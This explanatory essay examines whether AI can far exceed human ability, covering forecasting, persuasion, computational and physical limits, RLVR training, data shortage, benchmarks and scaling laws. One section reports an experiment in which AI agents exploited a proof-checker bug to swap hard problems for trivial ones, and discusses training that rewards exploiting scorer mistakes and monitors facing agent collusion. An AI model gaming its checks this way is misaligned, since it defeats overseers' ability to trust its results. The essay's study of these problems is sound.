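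A 2025 experiment raised the possibility of much longer forecasts. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would have made its past forecasts more accurate. With these changes, the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But finding the changes required data on the later weather, which a real forecaster doesn't have. The result may also be partly a product of the model, because other researchers had found that a similar AI model doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that sets the two-week limit. The experiment suggests that the limit deserves more study, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast a month ahead.

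### Predicting political events

No known equation describes how errors grow in forecasts of elections and wars, so it's harder to say how much room there is above the best human forecasters. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They consider chess unusual in leaving a lot of room above human performance, and expect people to be close to the limit on many real tasks because much of the remaining error can't be eliminated. According to the British magazine Prospect, they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as revolutions.

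The idea of irreducible error is easiest to see in the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it a chance f, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)<sup>2</sup>

and lower is better. No forecaster with the same information can reduce the first term. Suppose an election candidate has a 90 per cent chance of winning and an expert says 80 per cent. The expert's expected score is 0.10 and a perfect forecaster's is 0.09. The perfect forecaster has removed all of the avoidable error, but her score is only 10 per cent better.

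In practice nobody knows the true chances, so researchers compare forecasters with each other. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to the start of 2028. In 2025, an AI system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting contest on the website Metaculus.

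Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI won't forecast meaningfully better than trained people. To refute them, AI would have to clearly outperform teams as well as individuals, not just match them. Tournaments may also take a long time to show whether AI is better at forecasting rare events. If one forecaster gives each of 300 unlikely events a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 3 per cent chance, the first expects three to happen and the second expects nine. It takes hundreds of such questions to tell them apart, and many more if the events tend to happen together, as revolutions sometimes do.

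Even if AI forecasting never becomes much more accurate than people, it could be useful because it is cheap. A government that can afford to ask superforecasters 100 questions a year could ask a model 10,000.

### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The largest relevant study is from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers measured how much further opinions moved than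 they did after a chat about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time for research. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) | AI's shift as a multiple of theirs |
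|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, 3.2 times as much.

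A tenfold advantage over the debaters, who were the best human persuaders, was probably impossible on this test. It would have required moving ratings by an average of 83 points, but someone who starts at 40 can move up by only 60.

The AI's advantage came mainly from writing more in less time. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours practising with a coaching tool. Those debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the improvement was due to chance.

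The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The AI's advantage looks more like speed than a deep understanding of people, though the difference may not matter to an advertiser trying to persuade them.

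The effects also faded. Among participants who returned for a follow-up after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

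These results are strong evidence against the view that skilled people are already as persuasive as anyone could be in a text conversation. But they don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a donor loses at most £1 and may be glad to have given it, and changing your mind about a policy isn't usually against your interests. The participants were also talking to strangers and had agreed to take part in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues note that human persuaders might do better face to face, or with someone who already trusts them.

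Human teams might also do better than these persuaders, who worked alone, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't type while they waited for a reply. If the volume of information explains most of the AI's lead, a team with a good library of prepared arguments might close much of the gap. A better test of the prediction would pit such a team against AI on a decision that required people to give up something substantial, but that test would be hard to run ethically.

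### Undecidable and hard problems

Some problems have no general solution. The best known is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. If one did, we could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stop" and stops if the answer is "run forever". The first program would be wrong about the second whichever answer it gave.

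This proof applies to any superintelligence that runs on a computer, but it places little limit on individual cases. People and machines can show that most ordinary programs stop. An AI could settle ten times as many open cases as human mathematicians without having a method that works for every program. Similarly, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. There are still a huge number of provable statements that nobody has proved yet.

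Other problems have a solution that may take too long to find. Suppose a company wants to choose parcels that exactly fill a van. There are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to select from n parcels, so each extra parcel doubles the number of selections. A computer ten times as fast can check every selection for only about 3.3 more parcels in the same time. As with weather forecasts, a tenfold increase in the input adds a fixed amount to the result.

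Good approximations often avoid this difficulty. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every town once and returns to the start. Nobody knows a method that is always fast and always finds the best route, but researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that they can prove is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. The proof that such problems are hard concerns the worst cases, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions in practice often do well with far less computing power than the worst case requires. Similarly, perfect play in chess and Go would take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, but programs play superbly on normal boards without playing perfectly.

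An approximate answer doesn't help when only an exact one counts. A thief whose guess at an encryption key is 99 per cent correct still can't read the message. Designers of encryption choose problems that seem hard in almost every case, so even a system far more intelligent than people may be unable to solve them.

Claims that a problem is hard are usually conjectures. Nobody has proved that the travelling salesman problem lacks a fast exact method, although most computer scientists believe it does. Under a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve one standard logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of this hypothesis among recent products of AI. Even a correct refutation might give a method too slow to be useful. But an intelligent system might find better methods as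 well as run existing ones faster, so we can't reliably tell from today's list of hard problems what it could never do.

### Physical limits compared with the brain

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Estimates of how much it computes vary widely, because nobody knows which details of its activity matter. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second plausible, and thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough.

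Physics sets a minimum energy for computation that erases information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit uses at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts could pay for nearly 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. That is 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure and almost 70 times his highest. A machine could in principle compute more than ten times as much as a brain on the same power. It might do better still with reversible computation, which avoids erasing information, although practical reversible machines are hard to build.

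The speed of light leaves even more room in a small machine. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. Light is three million times faster and takes half a nanosecond. But the limit matters for very large systems, because light takes 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a system that thinks a million times faster than a person, that delay would be like waiting almost 19 hours for a message. A planet-sized AI might therefore have to work more like a collection of separate minds than a single mind.

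Two further limits are so high that they hardly matter for a comparison with people. Under Bremermann's limit, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. For a computer with the mass of a brain, that is around 10<sup>35</sup> times Carlsmith's middle estimate, if we count one bit per operation. A computer running near this limit would be more like an explosion than a usable machine. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy, and is about 10<sup>42</sup> bits for something with the size and mass of a brain. No known technology comes close to either limit.

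These limits restrict computation, but Genewein and colleagues say they don't make it easy to predict what an ASI could achieve with it, such as whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. For some tasks, even a vast increase in computing power would help only slightly. If the company with the van relied on checking every possible selection of parcels, a computer 10<sup>35</sup> times as fast would let it handle only about 116 more.

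## Training and testing systems beyond human knowledge

A task may allow performance well above the human level even if no one knows how to train a system to reach it. In pre-training, language models learn to imitate people by predicting the next word of human writing. If a model learned to predict the moves of mediocre chess players perfectly, it would play mediocre chess, blunders included. The same reasoning suggests that a model trained on human work can at best equal the people who produced it.

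This argument is weaker than it looks, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made this point in 2023. Suppose a textbook prints the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Pre-training therefore rewards some abilities that the writers lacked. It probably teaches them inefficiently, since a model can improve its predictions much more easily by learning grammar and common facts.

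### Averaging out individual mistakes

Even plain imitation can produce a model that outperforms the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a language model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They proved that a setting called temperature can make this possible. A language model gives each possible next move a probability p<sub>i</sub>, and at temperature T it chooses that move with probability

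q<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

Suppose that 60 per cent of players find the right move in some position, and that 20 per cent choose each of two blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and plays the right move 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 82 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.9 per cent. At low temperatures the model plays the most popular move in almost every position, which no individual player does.

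A low temperature helps only when the most popular move is right. If 60 per cent of players would make the same mistake, the model will make it nearly every time. The method also can't find a good move that none of the players would have considered. It can make a model better than each of the players it learned from, but only about as good as their combined vote.

### Self-play and verifiable rewards

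DeepMind's AlphaZero went much further because it had no human teachers. Its neural network suggests promising moves for a position. A search program then explores those moves several turns ahead and usually finds something better than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusts the network to suggest the better move straight away, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves. This works because a program can apply the rules of the game to determine who won, quickly and without error.

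Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies a similar idea to language models. The model attempts a problem, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / σ

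where r<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward for the group and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong attempt gets about −0.6. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so the reward doesn't favour human methods over better ones.

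The method works poorly on problems the model rarely solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of any success in eight, and it may never solve a problem far beyond its ability. Self-play mostly avoids this weakness because a program that plays Go against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it wins often.

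### Does this training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a long dispute by arguing that RLVR only draws out what the base model, the model before this training, could already do. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

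pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A problem that a model solves in 1 per cent of attempts will usually count as unsolved after one attempt but as solved after 256.

The models with RLVR did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested an alternative, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, and found that it did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

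One possible flaw is that a base model with hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another AI model to judge the reasoning behind far more answers. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the RLVR model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts. Their result depends on the AI judge, though they checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues' check covered only 31 problems.

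Other researchers found problems that a model could solve only after the training. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that had to find its way through pictures of mazes. The base model never solved mazes that needed at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 attempts. After RLVR, it could handle routes of about six steps and solved around 10 per cent of the mazes with two turns.

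Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found gains of this kind in mathematics too, but larger losses hid them. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a greater number. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the success rate on a single attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Most of the training went to problems that the model could already solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model could learn from these problems because each wrong answer earned a reward of −1, which showed it which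 answers to avoid.

The most careful re-examination, Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), casts doubt on much of the original evidence. It tested nine publicly available RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one narrowly met a statistical standard for having first led and then fallen behind its base model, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The limit on answer length also distorts the results, because base models tend to give longer answers. In one comparison, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6 per cent of the base model's answers but only 12.2 per cent of the trained model's.

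Yang tested models on 1,060 fresh competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two small models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. The losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On 2 to 3 per cent of the problems the base model had solved, training made the model repeat a single wrong answer. But other problems that the base model had barely solved typically became two to seven times easier.

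The loss is real in some cases, though. Yang trained four models with RLVR from the same small base model, and all four fell behind it at around 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, modelling training as shifting probability between strategies that the model uses on many problems. If each strategy suits only certain problems, any shift that raises average success must lower success on some problem.

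It's also unclear how far RLVR can teach new methods. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well but usually failed on problems that required two of them together, and their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through RLVR to solve problems with three to five parts, but a model that knew the individual steps and had never seen them combined didn't improve. The paper notes that the second result conflicts with an earlier experiment in which RLVR did teach a model to combine skills.

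Stronger help seems to overcome this difficulty. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 percentage points above the base model's, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the method needs a teacher who can solve the problems, and a system already better than everyone has no such teacher.

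The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one. Standard RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally, but it also adds some new abilities and removes a few old ones. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right at different stages of training, because training first concentrates on answers that already work and may reach rarer ones if it continues long enough.

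Even if RLVR only made models more reliable, that wouldn't limit them to human level. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 10 per cent of the time, so it completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but it succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it for the task. Likewise, a program that plays random legal moves will eventually play a perfect game of Go, but we wouldn't normally say that it already knows how to play.

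### The shortage of human text

Developers have improved models partly by training each new one on more text, but people don't write fast enough for this to continue. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and others that developers could run out of text within the decade, with training sets reaching the size of the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A larger stock wouldn't delay the shortage for long. If training sets grow 2.5-fold each year, a stock ten times the size of today's sets would last two and a half years, and doubling that stock would add only nine months.

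Supplies of images, audio and especially video may last longer than text. AI can also produce unlimited text, but in 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found some evidence that models degenerate when each is trained indiscriminately on the output of the last. To see why, suppose that a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and that each new model learns from 10,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37 per cent chance that the fact never appears in the first batch, in which case no later model can learn it from this source.

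Synthetic data works much better when it is filtered. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of its answers right and writes ten solutions to each of 1,000 problems. A program that checks the answers can discard about 8,000 wrong solutions and keep about 2,000 right ones, which are better than the model's usual work. Genewein and colleagues describe other sources of data, such as simulations and interactions between AI agents, which grow with computing power rather than with the number of human writers. Developers already rely less on human text. In the past year, the stages of training after pre-training, which often use synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pre-training or more.

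The researchers conclude that the shortage may slow progress but probably won't stop it. That seems right for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In subjects where nobody can reliably filter out errors, more synthetic text may only repeat the model's existing mistakes.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, thinks the content of human text may be a more serious limit than the amount. He hypothesizes an "abstraction barrier": systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. He argues that computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because this takes an agent that experiences the world and connects it to symbols. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on text that reflects the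 science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts like universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

No individual person could have done that either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's *Principia* and general relativity, and thousands of people contributed mathematics and experiments in that time. Failing this test would show that a model can't replace the whole of science, but the model could still be far better than any scientist. Genewein and colleagues partly agree, since they think the barrier might limit individual systems but not large groups of them.

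A few researchers have trained models only on historical text, which allows a rough version of the experiment. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. A smaller model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further to reason about experiments that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on its developer's own physics test. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of discovery, because someone who knew modern physics had chosen which experiments to show it.

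These models are also too weak to settle the question. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that GPT-1900 got 23.9 per cent on a set of difficult school science questions and the talkie model got 35.6 per cent. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 per cent. A model that does this badly on school science wouldn't be expected to discover relativity, even if there were no abstraction barrier. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the talkie model was trained on. Far too little writing survives from before Newton to train a model on that scale.

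Later knowledge can also leak into the training data, for example through a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* checks for this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can answer questions about events after its cutoff must have been trained on later text. But a weak model may fail to reproduce what was in its training data, so a low score doesn't prove that the data are free of later text.

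### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a better place to look for results beyond human knowledge, because AI systems have produced many of them and some are easy to check. If a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can confirm that every step follows from the last. A person still has to read the formal statement to check that it means what the author says it means.

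| Result | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Fluids under an outside force can develop infinite speeds in finite time (Navier–Stokes equations) | OpenAI's own report |
| Hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch | Lean proofs for many of them |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups | A proposed proof in Lean |
| Refutations of the exponential time hypothesis | Candidates only |
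| Faster ways to multiply matrices | Anyone can multiply out the formulas and compare |

The list comes from Genewein and colleagues. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without a formal proof might contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). The matrix methods and the Lean proofs have the best support because outsiders can check them without trusting the company or the model.

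If even a modest share of these results are correct, models can do more than repeat what people have written. The results don't refute Lerchner, however, because a proof can be new while using only familiar concepts, as most human proofs do, and mathematics doesn't require extracting concepts from observations of the physical world. An AI that introduced a new concept that scientists then found they needed would be better evidence against the barrier. But proofs may not need new concepts to support a claim that AI is ten times better than mathematicians, as long as they are correct and people want them.

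### How quickly tests wear out

Developers need tests as well as training methods, and recent tests have not stayed useful for long. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because Epoch had by then corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43.

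Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, six months after the best model had scored 0.5 per cent at the test's launch. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other companies' models, but the higher one suggests that the test has little room left to measure improvement.

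These results don't show how far above people a system is. Humans can solve every ARC-AGI-3 puzzle, so a system with a perfect score would only match them. A small test can also miss rare mistakes. A system that solved all 43 FrontierMath problems might still fail almost 7 per cent of similar problems, so the test couldn't distinguish it from one that fails a tenth as often.

Errors in the tests make this worse. Epoch says its corrections addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. If 2 per cent of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a flawless system scores 98 per cent, and the test cannot measure a reduction in errors from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

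### Training against a faulty scorer

An inaccurate score does more damage in training than in testing, because training changes the model to get more of whatever the scorer rewards. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers. On a problem that a model solves half the time, 99 per cent of the rewarded answers are correct. On a problem that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1 per cent are. Systems meant to go beyond human ability spend much of their training on very hard problems, where this scorer would mostly train them to exploit the scorer's mistakes, even though it works well on ordinary problems.

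Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some objected, tried to warn the organisers and then started a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. Formal proof is among the most reliable kinds of scoring, so this failure suggests that less exact methods may be vulnerable too.

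The problem is worst for open-ended work. A person can't reliably score a 50-year economic plan that is better than any she could write, and waiting to see whether it works would take 50 years. If training rewards plans that experts like, it may produce plans that are more convincing rather than better. An expert's approval might still be enough to train a system up to her level, and often somewhat beyond it, since people can recognise many good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

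### Scoring work that people cannot do

Many problems are much easier to check than to solve, so developers can train and test systems beyond human level in some fields. Anyone can write a hard factoring problem by multiplying two large primes. In Hernández-Orallo's sequence test, the examiner likewise starts with the rule and generates the sequence from it, so a small model can certify questions that much stronger models fail to answer. Such tests stay useful longer because the examiner can keep making new and harder questions.

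However, skill at generated puzzles may be weak evidence of skill at other work. SuperARC, another generated test, measures how well a system finds short programs that explain a sequence. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that the leading models of the time mostly repeated the sequence back instead of finding a rule. The study presents this as evidence that language models were far from AGI. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, allows more than one reasonable continuation and treats the cultural knowledge that models rely on as contamination. The weak results from 2025 are also poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

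Genewein and colleagues suggest contests between AI systems as another source of scores. Two systems can keep challenging each other at any level of ability, and the winner is clear if the rules are. But a contest only shows which system is better at the game, and systems that improve together can still share a serious weakness. The Go programs that beat every human and then lost to an adversary had trained against copies of themselves.

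Judging a system by real scientific results avoids some of these problems. A clinical trial can show whether a new drug helps patients even if nobody understands how the AI found it. But such results are rare and slow. A three-year trial produces one result, while reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can use millions of graded answers in a single training run. A system trained only on real discoveries would get very little feedback on any of the steps that led to them.

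AI judges could supply much more feedback. One approach, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, breaks a hard task into parts that a weaker system or a person can manage, then trains the next system on the combined result. For example, if an AI writes a 1,000-page engineering design, separate judges could check each calculation and each claim about materials. This works well when the parts can be checked independently, but it can miss a fatal flaw that shows only when the parts are considered together.

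AI judges can also share the errors of the system they judge. If both learned from the same data, the judge may approve the mistakes that most need to be removed in training, and adding more copies of the judge won't help much. In the simulated conference, some agents noticed and reported the cheating, so AI monitors can catch problems that the automatic scorer misses. Genewein and colleagues think such monitors would need authority to intervene and protection against collusion and persuasion by the agents they watch. Until someone shows that this works on open-ended tasks, the case for systems far beyond human level is strongest in mathematics, programming and other fields where answers can be checked easily and exactly.

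## Compute, energy and money

Training takes a great deal of computing power, even in fields where answers are easy to check, and developers have improved their models largely by using more of it. How much ability a model gains from ten times the compute depends on how we measure ability. If ability also rose tenfold, building a system ten times better than a human would be mostly a matter of money.

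### What ten times the compute buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers spend more compute on training it. They measured error by the "loss", the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. Kaplan's was roughly

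L ∝ C<sup>−0.05</sup>

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. A developer who wanted to cut it to a tenth would need 10<sup>20</sup> times the compute.

This formula treats all the loss as reducible, but nobody can predict every word that a person will write. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula with a fixed minimum loss. If developers choose the best balance of model size and training text, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 30 per cent. Cutting that part tenfold takes about 3 million times the compute, compared with 10<sup>20</sup> times for a tenfold cut under the earlier formula. Extrapolations this long depend heavily on the choice of formula.

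Prediction error is also a poor guide to ability. Suppose a model writes a 1,300-token solution to a mathematics problem, and its success depends on one token, where it chooses a method. If the probability of the right choice rises from 1 to 90 per cent, the loss on that token falls by 4.5. Averaged over the whole solution, loss falls by only 0.0035, less than 0.2 per cent of a typical loss of 2, yet the model now usually solves the problem. Better guesses about names and formatting could reduce loss much more but help hardly anyone. We therefore can't conclude from the 11 per cent figure that more compute is nearly useless, or from the smooth curve that it will bring new abilities.

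More recent results measure success on tasks. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that, by Ord's reading of these charts, a hundred times the test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from test-time compute.

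If the odds of success grew steadily between those points on the charts, they quadrupled with each tenfold increase in test-time compute and doubled with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. At those rates, raising the odds tenfold would take about 46 times the test-time compute or about 2,000 times the reinforcement learning.

Epoch warns against relying on these numbers, because OpenAI removed the values from the horizontal axis and the charts have few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, an improved method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as GRPO, the common method described in the last section. However, the study used far less compute than OpenAI used for o1.

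Developers can also use less compute for training and more at test time. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much test-time compute. Models with more training score higher at any level of test-time compute, so the best results still require both. Larger models also gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, so the trade is least attractive for the work where a system far above human level would be most useful.

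### An exchange rate between compute and IQ

One argument from an AI forum equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with a gain of about 50 IQ points. AI models typically improve from 10 to 90 per cent on a new test in about a year, during which effective compute grows roughly tenfold. Among people, the chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about 50 IQ points. If these are equal gains in ability, IQ rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

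Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases. The author expects at most about five to come from more efficient chips, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Better algorithms could supply another five, the author guesses. The other eight would have to come from using more power and materials. Even a computer that used the Sun's entire output might have only about 10<sup>25</sup> times the capacity of today's AI chips. The author therefore estimates a maximum IQ of around 2,000 for anything built in the solar system.

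The weakest part of the argument is the exchange rate, which the author thinks could be anywhere from 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase. Reaching an IQ of 1,000 takes 36 tenfold increases at 25 points each, but only nine at 100 points, which is fewer than the ten the author expects from chips and algorithms. A twofold error in this rough estimate can therefore reverse the conclusion that chips and algorithms aren't enough.

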